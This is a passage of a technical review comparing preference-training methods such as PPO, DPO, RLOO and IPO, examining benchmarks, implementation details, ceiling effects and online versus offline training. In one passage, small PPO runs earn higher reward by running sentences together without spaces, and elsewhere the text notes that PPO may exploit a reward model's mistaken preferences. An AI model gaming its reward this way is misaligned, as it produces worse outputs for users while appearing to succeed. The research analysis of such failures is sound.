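The paper lists more than 20 implementation details, several of which sound trivial. A language model ends its text with a special end token, and training code fills out the shorter texts in a batch with a padding token. Programmers often use the same token for both. Code that ignores padding then ignores the end token along with it, so the model never learns to stop and its summaries run on. The reward model learns to give a score only at the end token, so a summary cut off before that point has no meaningful score. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed score of −1, which also discouraged rambling. They switched off dropout, the random disabling of parts of the network during training, because PPO compares a response's probability before and after an update, and dropout changes that probability even without an update.

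Getting any of these wrong produces a weak baseline but no error message. Rescaling the rewards within each batch, which is optional, made summaries shorter and lowered the win rate. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, models trained with and without rescaling did about equally well, so most of the drop came from length.

In two of the PPO runs with the smallest model, KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. These runs earned *more* reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the posters' less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. A group that trained a one-billion-parameter model with only one seed could have reported PPO as a success or a failure, depending on the seed.

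Huang and colleagues trained DPO on the same pairs and checked how often its implied reward scored the summary that people preferred higher, but they did not compare DPO's win rate with PPO's. DPO's implied reward did so less often than a separate reward model at all three sizes and with all four seeds, though the team had not tuned DPO separately. They suspect that DPO's task is harder because a reward model can change its score through one final layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens.

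### Simpler online methods on both testbeds

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, asked whether language models need PPO's complications. PPO treats every token as a separate decision, uses a value model to forecast the reward, and limits the size of each update. The value model and the limit make sense for an agent that starts from random behaviour, because one bad update can ruin its training. After SFT, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible next tokens, so Ahmadian and colleagues expected its updates to be much more stable. They found that the limit took effect less than 5% of the time, and that removing it helped slightly if anything. Reward was highest when they credited tokens with the score the response received instead of the value model's forecast.

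They therefore turned to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and treated the whole response as one decision. Their preferred version, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. The gradient is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

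where $R$ is the reward model's score minus the penalty for drift. Suppose four responses earn 1, 2, 3 and 6. The others average 2 for the last response, so RLOO pushes its probability up with weight 4. For the first response they average about 3.7, so RLOO pushes its probability down. No value model is needed.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR and HH, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH. They used GPT-4 to compare the outputs for 1,000 test prompts with TL;DR's reference summaries or HH's chosen responses. The training methods included RAFT, which samples several responses and trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring one, and a "vanilla" policy gradient, which is roughly PPO without its limit on updates or its forecasts of reward.

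| Method | TL;DR, Pythia (win rate, %) | HH, Pythia (%) | HH, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, 1 sample | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

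On TL;DR, PPO leads DPO by one point, which is well within the noise for 1,000 prompts. DPO's four-point lead from 2023 has disappeared, but this result doesn't show that PPO is better.

On HH, DPO beat PPO by 10 points with Pythia and by 30 with Llama. I would not treat this as the missing confirmation of the 2023 ranking, because the PPO model was plainly working badly. With Llama, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 104.4 for DPO and about 60 for RLOO, and a stripped-down version of PPO scored 20 points higher. As in 2023, PPO was also the baseline in a paper arguing for a different method. The result is better evidence that PPO is easy to get wrong than that DPO is the stronger method.

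RLOO's advantage over DPO also varied. With four samples, RLOO led by 11 points on TL;DR and by about 5 on HH with Pythia, but by 2 on HH with Llama, a gap too small to distinguish from a tie with 1,000 prompts.

The Spearman correlation between the eight rows' rankings on TL;DR and on HH with Pythia is 0.71. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from DPO, which is last on TL;DR and fourth on HH. Without DPO, the correlation is 0.93, though some of the other seven are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The online methods rank in largely the same order on both testbeds, but the results differ on where DPO, the only offline method, belongs, which is the question researchers had been using the testbeds to answer.

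### A tuned PPO on dialogue and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues suspected in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that PPO's weak results in academic papers came from weak versions of PPO. They trained Llama-2-7B on HH with both methods and scored the responses with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project that was not used in training. The average scores were 0.532 for the SFT model, 0.611 for DPO and 0.718 for PPO.

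They also had GPT-4 compare the two models' responses to 100 test messages, using the instructions from the DPO paper. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and they counted the pair as a tie if its verdict changed with the order. PPO won 42 comparisons, DPO won 30, and 28 were ties. Human judges also preferred PPO, 45 to 29 with 26 ties.

The win rates are weaker evidence than the rewards. If the two models were equally good, a split as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about one time in five. The methods were nearly level against the dataset's chosen responses, the baseline used in 2023. PPO won 57 and lost 22, while DPO won 55 and lost 24. The human verdicts also favour PPO, so it probably was somewhat better here, but it is hard to say by how much.

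Xu and colleagues next compared DPO and PPO on competitive programming, using CodeLlama models of up to 34 billion parameters. Running test cases shows whether a program is correct, so they could train PPO on an exact reward, 10 if the program passed every test and 0 otherwise. On CodeContests, a collection of difficult problems, they generated 1,000 programs per problem with each model, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of the test problems after PPO, 15.2% after SFT alone and none after DPO.

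A score of zero means that training broke the model, but the cause could be either the algorithm or the settings. After one pass through the correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, the DPO model wrote a lot of meaningless code. Xu and colleagues varied the batch size for DPO but kept the learning rate fixed. I would give this result little more weight than the failed PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues downloaded for their dialogue experiment.

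The results for *iterative* DPO are more informative. In this version the current model writes new responses, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs before the cycle starts again. It solved 3.2% of the CodeContests problems. On APPS, another collection of programming problems, it did worse than SFT at every model size. These are the shares of introductory problems solved within five attempts:

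| CodeLlama model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO beat iterative DPO each time, but with the smallest model PPO did not improve on SFT either. Unfamiliar data might explain some of DPO's poor results. When none of the model's five attempts at a problem was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, and this must have happened often on hard problems. Noisy labels cannot explain DPO's results, because the tests label solutions almost perfectly.

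Xu and colleagues also found that DPO was much more sensitive than PPO to the model it started from. With the 13-billion-parameter model on APPS, using the pretrained model as the reference instead of the SFT model lowered PPO's average score from 15.1% to 13.8% and DPO's from 12.8% to 0.24%. They attribute DPO's sensitivity to the mismatch between the model's own outputs and the preference data, and support this with a small theoretical example in which DPO favours a response that the preference data never included.

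In both sentiment control and competitive programming, the researcher knows the true reward. DPO beat PPO on sentiment, even when PPO trained on the true reward, but PPO clearly beat DPO on programming. The two experiments differ in many other ways, including the PPO implementation, but anyone who used the sentiment result to choose a method for programming would have picked the weaker one.

### The weak PPO that passed on HH

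Xu and colleagues tested what PPO needed by starting from a basic version with batches of 64 and adding three changes in turn. The first was *advantage normalisation*. A response's advantage is how much better it did than expected, and normalising rescales the advantages within a batch so that the size of an update does not depend on the scale of the rewards. The second was a much larger batch, 512 by default. The third updated the reference model as a slow running average of the policy, so the KL penalty no longer kept the policy close to the original SFT model. The HH column below gives the average reward for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the other columns give the share of problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved.

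| Version | HH (reward) | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

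The three changes hardly matter on HH, where basic PPO already achieves about 94% of the tuned version's improvement over SFT. On introductory programming problems, basic PPO solves fewer than half as many as the SFT model it started from, while the tuned version solves more than the SFT model. Anyone who checked their code only on HH would have concluded that it worked and missed a fault that is obvious on the coding problems.

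This comparison calls for some caution because the dialogue runs used a smaller model than the coding runs, and nobody knows how much better a response scoring 0.718 is than one scoring 0.706. The rewards also differ. A learned reward model gives every response a graded score, whereas a program that fails one test gets no reward, so a small batch of programs may contain very little to learn from. This difference is one reason success on HH is a poor guide to whether a PPO implementation is sound.

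The table also shows that the three changes were not what put PPO ahead of DPO on HH. Basic PPO scored 0.706 without them, already far above DPO's 0.611. Some other difference must explain why PPO lost to DPO by 30 points in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset. It may be how each group credited tokens for the final score, since Xu and colleagues used the setting that had earned the most reward in Ahmadian and colleagues' trials. The two groups also used different measures, and neither paper establishes the cause. The three changes don't explain PPO's loss on sentiment in 2023 either, because Rafailov and colleagues' improved version already had normalised rewards and batches of 1,024.

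### An error in IPO

Results for methods other than PPO also depend on the code. In January 2024, Hugging Face released a comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO, according to the project's news list on Ecosyste.ms, an index of scientific software. Although the comparison tested ten values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 0.9, for two chat models, Hugging Face reportedly revised the results after an error was found in the IPO implementation in TRL, its library for preference training. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives*, a series of guides to these methods, warned readers that, because of "a discrepancy", they needed the development version of TRL to use IPO.

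Tuning $\beta$ cannot correct a wrong loss function, so a score from the faulty code does not measure IPO's performance. Shared libraries make this worse, because ten groups testing IPO with the same library may all get the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

### The same data, judged on eleven benchmarks

Ivison, Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). They started from Tülu 2 13B, an openly released chat model based on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the same pairs and took the prompts from the same dataset, so both methods used the same labels.

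They scored the models on 11 benchmarks grouped into six categories. PPO's overall average was higher than DPO's on all five datasets, by a mean of 0.7 points. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points, for the overall average and the four categories in which the methods differed most.

| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
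| Chatbot Arena (2023) | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| HH | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

On HH, PPO averaged 57.9 overall and DPO 57.8, so a researcher who trained only on HH and compared only these averages would have seen practically no difference between the methods.

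PPO's average advantage of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic responses. Training on that data made the model less safe with both methods, but more so with DPO. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. DPO scored higher than PPO on truthfulness on every dataset except UltraFeedback.

Coding is the only one of the six categories in which PPO beat DPO on all five datasets. The SFT model scored 45.1 on coding. PPO raised that score on all five datasets, while DPO lowered it on three, to as little as 39.0 on Nectar. Xu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but the gap here is a few points rather than a collapse, and the training used general preference data with no test cases. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that their PPO models were far more likely to reason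 step by step on mathematical problems, even without examples to copy, which may explain the gains in reasoning.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO, changing the training data moved the overall average by more than six points, from 54.7 with Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. When Ivison and colleagues replaced PPO's 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose by only 0.6 points.

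### The case for DPO

The best argument for still preferring DPO is that it takes less compute. In Huang and colleagues' TL;DR runs, PPO had to generate and score a million summaries, whereas DPO made one pass over 92,858 existing pairs. Lambert thinks DPO's biggest effect was to make it easier to start experimenting with this kind of training, because it needs less compute and is easier to get working. If DPO scores 0.7 points lower on a broad average, many groups would accept that and could put the resources they save into better data, which made a bigger difference in Ivison and colleagues' experiments.

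Another fair complaint is that Xu and colleagues carefully worked out what PPO needed but ran DPO at only one learning rate. DPO needs more tuning than its reputation suggests. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his course that people didn't find the right data and settings for DPO until about autumn 2023, several months after the DPO paper came out. *RLHF progress*, in the newsletter Interconnects, describes getting the learning rate right as a necessary part of scaling DPO to 70 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues did vary $\beta$ on HH. DPO's reward stayed between 0.597 and 0.611, but PPO's fell from 0.718 to 0.629 when they doubled $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2, and most of its lead disappeared.

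DPO's defenders can also argue that the comparison is unfair to any method that must learn from other models' responses. When Xu and colleagues let DPO train on its own outputs on HH, its reward rose from 0.611 to 0.678, more than half of the way to PPO's. GPT-4 then preferred PPO's responses 36 times and iterative DPO's 28 times, with 36 ties, and human judges split 38 to 33. These margins are too small to show a difference. Much of PPO's advantage on HH therefore probably came from fresh data rather than from the algorithm. But iterative DPO saves less work than standard DPO, because on dialogue it needs a reward model and newly generated responses, and it did not make DPO competitive on code.

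The last reply is that a reward model may overrate PPO, because PPO trains a policy to score well on another reward model and the two may share preferences that people don't. This objection applies to the most striking result on HH, 0.718 against 0.611, and is consistent with the much closer win rates in the same study. It doesn't apply to the programming results, which come from running the programs, or to Ivison and colleagues' benchmarks. Ahmadian and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge their win rates and did not check its judgements against people's.

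### Which claims held up

The claim that DPO is the better optimiser in general did not hold up. Its lead over PPO on TL;DR disappeared in the only later study that measured both methods' win rates there, and RLOO, an online method simpler than PPO, beat DPO by 11 points. In dialogue, the 2023 paper had no working PPO to compare with, and later studies found PPO ahead of DPO, level with it or far behind it, depending on the PPO implementation. On programming, PPO beat DPO.

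The more modest claim, that DPO improves on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in dialogue with little compute, replicated better. GPT-4 preferred Xu and colleagues' DPO model to their SFT model 53 times and preferred the SFT model only 16 times. DPO training on HH, Nectar and UltraFeedback also raised Tülu's overall average, but training on StackExchange or Chatbot Arena did not, so the benefit depends on the data.

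These studies neither repeated nor refuted DPO's win over PPO on sentiment, so that result still stands, but it predicted programming results poorly.

The largest policy in these comparisons had 34 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues used it only for code. On dialogue and summaries, the evidence stops at 13 billion, where implementing either method well mattered more than choosing between them. These results don't justify replacing "DPO beats PPO" with "PPO beats DPO" for the largest current models.

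## Which features of a task decide which method wins?

DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of film reviews but lost to it on programming problems. Weak implementations and poor settings explain some such disagreements, but tasks also differ in ways that favour one method or hide the difference between two. If a task is easy enough for a model, every method does well. The preference pairs can leave out much of what a model might write, which is a bigger problem for offline methods. Online methods seem to have an advantage when judging a response is much easier than writing one. As a result, TL;DR shows a clear benefit from online training but is a poor test for choosing among DPO's offline rivals.

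### Eight offline methods on easy and hard tasks

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight offline methods and tuned them in much the same way. For each method, they started from an SFT model and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and up to four learning rates.

The methods differ in how they use a preference pair. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the scores that the policy implies for the chosen and rejected responses (in DPO, $\beta h(y_w)$ and $\beta h(y_l)$). A *pairwise* loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, whereas a *pointwise* loss has a separate term for each response. Typical examples are

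$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. The pointwise methods are APO-Zero (Anchored Preference Optimization), NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment), Cal-DPO (Calibrated DPO) and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning). Cal-DPO combines a pairwise term with one that pulls each score towards a fixed target.

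Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TL;DR and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries of 500 posts with the reference summaries. They also trained Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, whose prompts cover coding, mathematics, creative writing and general knowledge. They scored the UltraFeedback models by their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

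| Method | Loss | TL;DR, 3B (%) | UltraFeedback, 3B (%) | UltraFeedback, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 |
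| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 |

On TL;DR, seven of the eight methods scored between 90 and 93%, with APO-Zero first. With the larger model on broader instructions, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one by at least 3.6 points, and APO-Zero scored about five points below ORPO, which had come seventh on TL;DR. The same split between pairwise and pointwise methods appeared on ArenaHard, another test of instruction-following, and when the team repeated the UltraFeedback training with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

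The Spearman correlation between the TL;DR ranking and the 8B ranking is about −0.1. This is not really a ranking reversal, though, because TL;DR never established a ranking of the top seven. For DPO's 91.2% and APO-Zero's 92.6%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.912 \times 0.088}{500} + \frac{0.926 \times 0.074}{500}} \approx 0.017$$

The gap of 1.4 points is only about 0.8 standard errors, and a gap that size would need about 3,000 posts per method to reach two. But ASFT trails DPO by four points, about two standard errors, and it also came last with the 8B model, so the TL;DR test probably did identify the weakest method.

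TL;DR also revealed poor settings. ORPO and ASFT originally had no $\beta$ of this kind and combined supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with preference training in one stage. Giving them a separate SFT stage and then tuning an added $\beta$ made all eight methods comparable. The tuning alone raised ORPO's TL;DR win rate by 7 points and ASFT's by 43. Without that tuning, TL;DR would have shown a large gap between ASFT and DPO, mostly because of one missing setting.

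### How a ceiling hides differences

When every method scores above 90%, little room remains for a better one to show its advantage. This is a *ceiling effect*, and the Bradley-Terry model gives its size. Suppose a method wins a share $p$ of comparisons and a small improvement raises the quality of its responses by $\delta$. Its win rate then rises by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. With $n$ comparisons, the improvement measured in standard errors is

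$$\delta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$$

For a win rate $p$, $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25. At 91% it is 0.08, and detecting the same improvement takes about three times as many posts.

The ceiling depends on the baseline as well as the task. In 2023, DPO's summaries beat the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, a win rate at which the test is nearly as sensitive as it can be. Starting models have since improved, but the posters' summaries are the same, so the standard version of TL;DR has become less sensitive.

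A second experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues separates the difficulty of the test from the difficulty of the training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of mathematical solutions with each of the eight methods, then tested each trained model on several sets of problems whose answers are either right or wrong, so no judge was needed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the pairwise methods averaged 86.7% and the pointwise ones 86.4%, and the best single method was the pointwise Cal-DPO. On the harder MATH500, the pairwise methods averaged 54.6% and the pointwise ones 50.8%, and every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. Both tests used the same trained models, so the training had produced a difference that the easier test failed to show.

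### Does model capacity explain the pattern?

Harder prompts are not enough to separate the methods. The 3B Llama model was trained on the same UltraFeedback data as the 8B model, but its AlpacaEval scores across methods all fell between 10.3 and 11.4%, which Gorbatovski and colleagues describe as no clear separation.

Their own statistics are less clear-cut. They calculated how often a random split of the eight methods into two groups of four would give the first group a lead as large as the pairwise methods had. There are 70 such splits, so the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/70, or 0.014. With the 8B model, $p$ was at this minimum on all four scores they tested. With the 3B model, it was at the minimum on two, ArenaHard and the AlpacaEval win rate without the length correction, which means the four pairwise methods took the top four places on both. On the length-corrected score $p$ was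 0.057, and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it was 0.44. The pairwise lead on ArenaHard was 1.4 points with the 3B model and 4.9 with the 8B model, but the two leads are almost equal in proportion to the best scores, which were 6.8% and 21.5%.

Low scores therefore partly explain why the methods are hard to tell apart at 3B, since a win rate of 10% compresses differences as much as one of 90%. But even after conversion to Bradley-Terry quality, the pairwise lead on the length-corrected AlpacaEval score grew from roughly 0.05 to 0.27 between the two models, so something about the training probably changed too.

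Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste some of the model's capacity. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. The order is right, and the pairwise loss is $-\log\sigma(2) \approx 0.13$. If both scores drop by 2, the pairwise loss stays the same because the difference between them hasn't changed, but the pointwise loss falls from 1.36 to 0.63 because the rejected response now has a negative score. Pointwise training therefore encourages the model to shift all its scores for a prompt up or down, even when the shift doesn't improve their order.

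According to this account, a small model on a hard task cannot learn these shifts, so pointwise and pairwise losses do about equally well. A large model on an easy task can learn both the shifts and the right order. In between, pointwise training uses capacity the model needed for difficult pairs, so pairwise methods win.

To test the idea, the team trained tiny networks with one hidden layer on artificial data. Each prompt was a number between 0 and 1 with two responses, each of which had a quality score. In the biased version, the team added 0.9 to both scores whenever the prompt was below 0.5, so the same response was still better. Across 1,000 runs per setting, the methods' accuracy overlapped in networks with one hidden unit. With three units, the pairwise methods were more accurate, and with more than four, the accuracy of all the methods converged. Without this bias, the methods were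 equally accurate at every network size.

The toy experiment shows that the mechanism can produce the pattern, but it is weaker evidence that the mechanism did so in the Llama models. Gorbatovski and colleagues matched one hidden unit to the 3B model on UltraFeedback, three units to the 8B model, and the larger networks to TL;DR after seeing how each had turned out. Without a way to measure difficulty before training, almost any result could count as "too easy", "too hard" or "in between". They did measure the prompt-level bias remaining in the real models. As they expected, it was higher after pairwise training with the 8B model, but the 3B results were mixed. The mathematics results also show that a ceiling in the test is enough on its own to hide a difference.

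The amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data can also change the ranking. When Gorbatovski and colleagues gave the 8B model only 3% of the usual SFT data, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, though DPO and IPO stayed ahead of it. Above 5%, the pairwise methods were generally better. The team reused the settings it had tuned with the full SFT data, so poor tuning may explain some of the change.

### Responses missing from the preference data

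A preference dataset contains only a few of the many responses a model could write to each prompt. Xu and colleagues, who found that DPO performed poorly in their programming experiments, argue that it has too little control over the responses outside the dataset. They prove that the policies minimising the DPO loss include every policy PPO can reach by optimising a reward model that fits the data, plus some that PPO would never reach.

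Their example has one prompt and three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The dataset contains a single pair, in which a labeller preferred the first response to the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{a}{b}\right) = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

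Only the ratio of $b$ to $a$ matters. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b = 0$, whatever the value of $a$.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Labeller's choice | chosen | rejected | not in the data |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO policy in the table produces the third response 90% of the time, although nobody ever judged that response. PPO cannot learn this policy, because its best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which leaves the third response's probability at zero.

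The example is limited evidence about real models, because PPO's protection in it depends on a probability of exactly zero, and language models give nearly every response some small probability. Suppose the reference model writes the third response 0.1% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward model wrongly scores that response 1 point higher than the first. The formula for PPO's best policy then multiplies the third response's probability, relative to the first, by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the policy writes it more than 95% of the time. The KL penalty discourages such a shift but does not rule it out.

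The theorem also describes the points where the DPO loss is lowest, but training does not necessarily reach all of them. If the model had a separate adjustable number (a logit) for each of the three responses, DPO's gradient would raise the first logit, lower the second and leave the third unchanged. As the gap between the first two grew, the third response's probability would fall. The problem can arise in real networks because responses share parameters, so a change that makes one response less likely may make an unrelated one more likely.

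Xu and colleagues ran a small experiment with eight prompts, eight possible responses and only some of the pairs labelled. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes about missing responses, but PPO still learned the best policy because the KL penalty applied to every response the policy generated.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) describes how the DPO loss can improve while the win rate gets worse when the dataset is missing some responses. The model can rank the responses in the dataset more accurately while writing bad responses from outside it more often. Generating the dataset with the starting model does not fully solve this, because the model changes during training.

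Narrow tasks seldom expose the problem, probably because responses missing from the data do little harm there. In the 2023 sentiment test, the starting model had written all the pairs, so they resembled what the policy was likely to write, at least early in training. A TL;DR summary is only a few dozen tokens long and the post limits what it can sensibly contain, so if DPO shifts probability to a summary missing from the data, that summary may well be acceptable. A program that differs slightly from a correct one, however, usually fails. The same shift could therefore go unnoticed on TL;DR and do serious damage on code. This fits Xu and colleagues' results, although they did not isolate coverage as the cause.

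Probability moves away from the labelled responses even on narrow tasks. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tracked how likely their policies were to write the dataset's chosen responses. This likelihood fell during training on all four datasets, including summarisation and both halves of HH, most clearly in the offline runs. The measurement does not show which responses became more likely instead, or whether they were worse.

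### Is missing data the whole explanation?

If missing responses were the whole problem, adding them to the dataset should solve it. Tang and colleagues tested this with 770-million-parameter policies. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so the two differed in where the responses came from. In place of human labellers, they used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to relabel the datasets and later to evaluate the trained policies on 2,048 prompts.

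Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. Its lead was larger on TL;DR and HH helpfulness, and smaller on HH harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Online training also generally did better at the same KL divergence, so it was not winning merely by drifting further. The comparison was generous to the offline method, which had the best of several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online method used one fixed group of settings. (The team took some of these from earlier work that had tuned them extensively on summarisation.)

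Next they saved every response that the online policy had written during training, along with its label. Training offline on this record in its original order reproduces the online run. Training on it in random order gives the offline method the same responses, but no longer when the policy was likely to write them. The shuffled data brought little improvement on three of the datasets, and the offline method came close to the online one only on Chatbot Arena. Heavy shuffling hurt results but slight shuffling did not, so the responses need not come from exactly the current policy.

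Better responses did not help much either. The team generated a dataset with the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, but the offline policy trained on it was only slightly better than the SFT model. Generating data with a model close to the starting policy did work, and this resembles the first stage of online training. A dataset can therefore contain good responses and cover many possibilities but still be a poor match for the policy's own outputs.

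This is evidence against missing data as a complete explanation. Coverage may still matter, since shuffling changes the order of learning as well as the match between data and policy. The evaluation may also have favoured online training, because the golden model that scored the results also labelled the data used to train the preference models guiding it. All the policies were small, and Tang and colleagues warn that they did not use the best models available and that other datasets might give different results.

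Offline policies ranked responses better than online policies did, but wrote worse ones. Used as classifiers, offline policies picked the preferred response in 60 to 70% of pairs, compared with slightly under 50% for online policies. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy was a poor predictor of win rate. Separate preference models of the same size ranked responses better than either kind of policy, which suggests that learning to judge may be easier than learning to write.

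### When judging is easier than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why online training usually beats offline training. This is puzzling because a reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO uses, so it cannot contain any information about people's preferences that the pairs lack. Sampling responses from the policy adds no human judgements either. They prove that online and offline training end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards and training finds the best solution for each.

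To find out, they trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO for both offline and online training. The offline version learned from the human-labelled pairs. The online version was one round of iterative DPO, with a reward model trained on those same pairs. The reward model ranked 25 of the policy's summaries of each post, and the top and bottom ones became a new preference pair. Both versions used the same training settings. They sampled only once at the start, instead of throughout training, to keep the two versions as similar as possible.

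GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, with three training runs per method. Online DPO led offline DPO by about 10 to 12 points, and the lead stayed roughly constant as Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of preference data. With 600 posts, that gap is more than three standard errors. They had tuned offline DPO extensively and it scored much higher than in earlier papers, so it was not a weak baseline. Both versions used DPO, so the difference between PPO and DPO cannot explain the gap.

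Swamy and colleagues considered coverage as one explanation for the gap between online and offline methods. By their account, *The Importance of Online Data* proves that offline methods need broader coverage than online ones because offline methods cannot reliably keep the policy close to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but point out that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closes only part of it in other studies. In their own experiments, nearly tripling the online training data with extra posts barely changed the win rate. A further round of online training still helped when all the original pairs came from the SFT model, so the diversity of the human-labelled dataset could not explain the benefit either.

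One proposed explanation for online training's advantage over offline DPO is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. On this account, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the available pairs, and online training then looks for a policy that does well by that rule. Offline DPO has to find the policy directly among many more possibilities. As evidence, reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models the same size as the policy. Much larger ones brought no clear improvement.

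If this is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. The first test used two-word summaries. Choosing two words takes almost no planning, so a model that can judge such summaries should also be able to write a good one. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs, wrote the reference summaries and judged the results on 6,000 posts. A round of online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about one point, roughly one standard error if the two sets of results are independent.

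The second test made judging harder. Swamy and colleagues replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. To judge a summary by this score, a reward model would need to infer the reference, and a model that could do that could also output the reference as its summary. Online training again brought no improvement over offline DPO. Another pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so the lack of improvement was not a ceiling effect.

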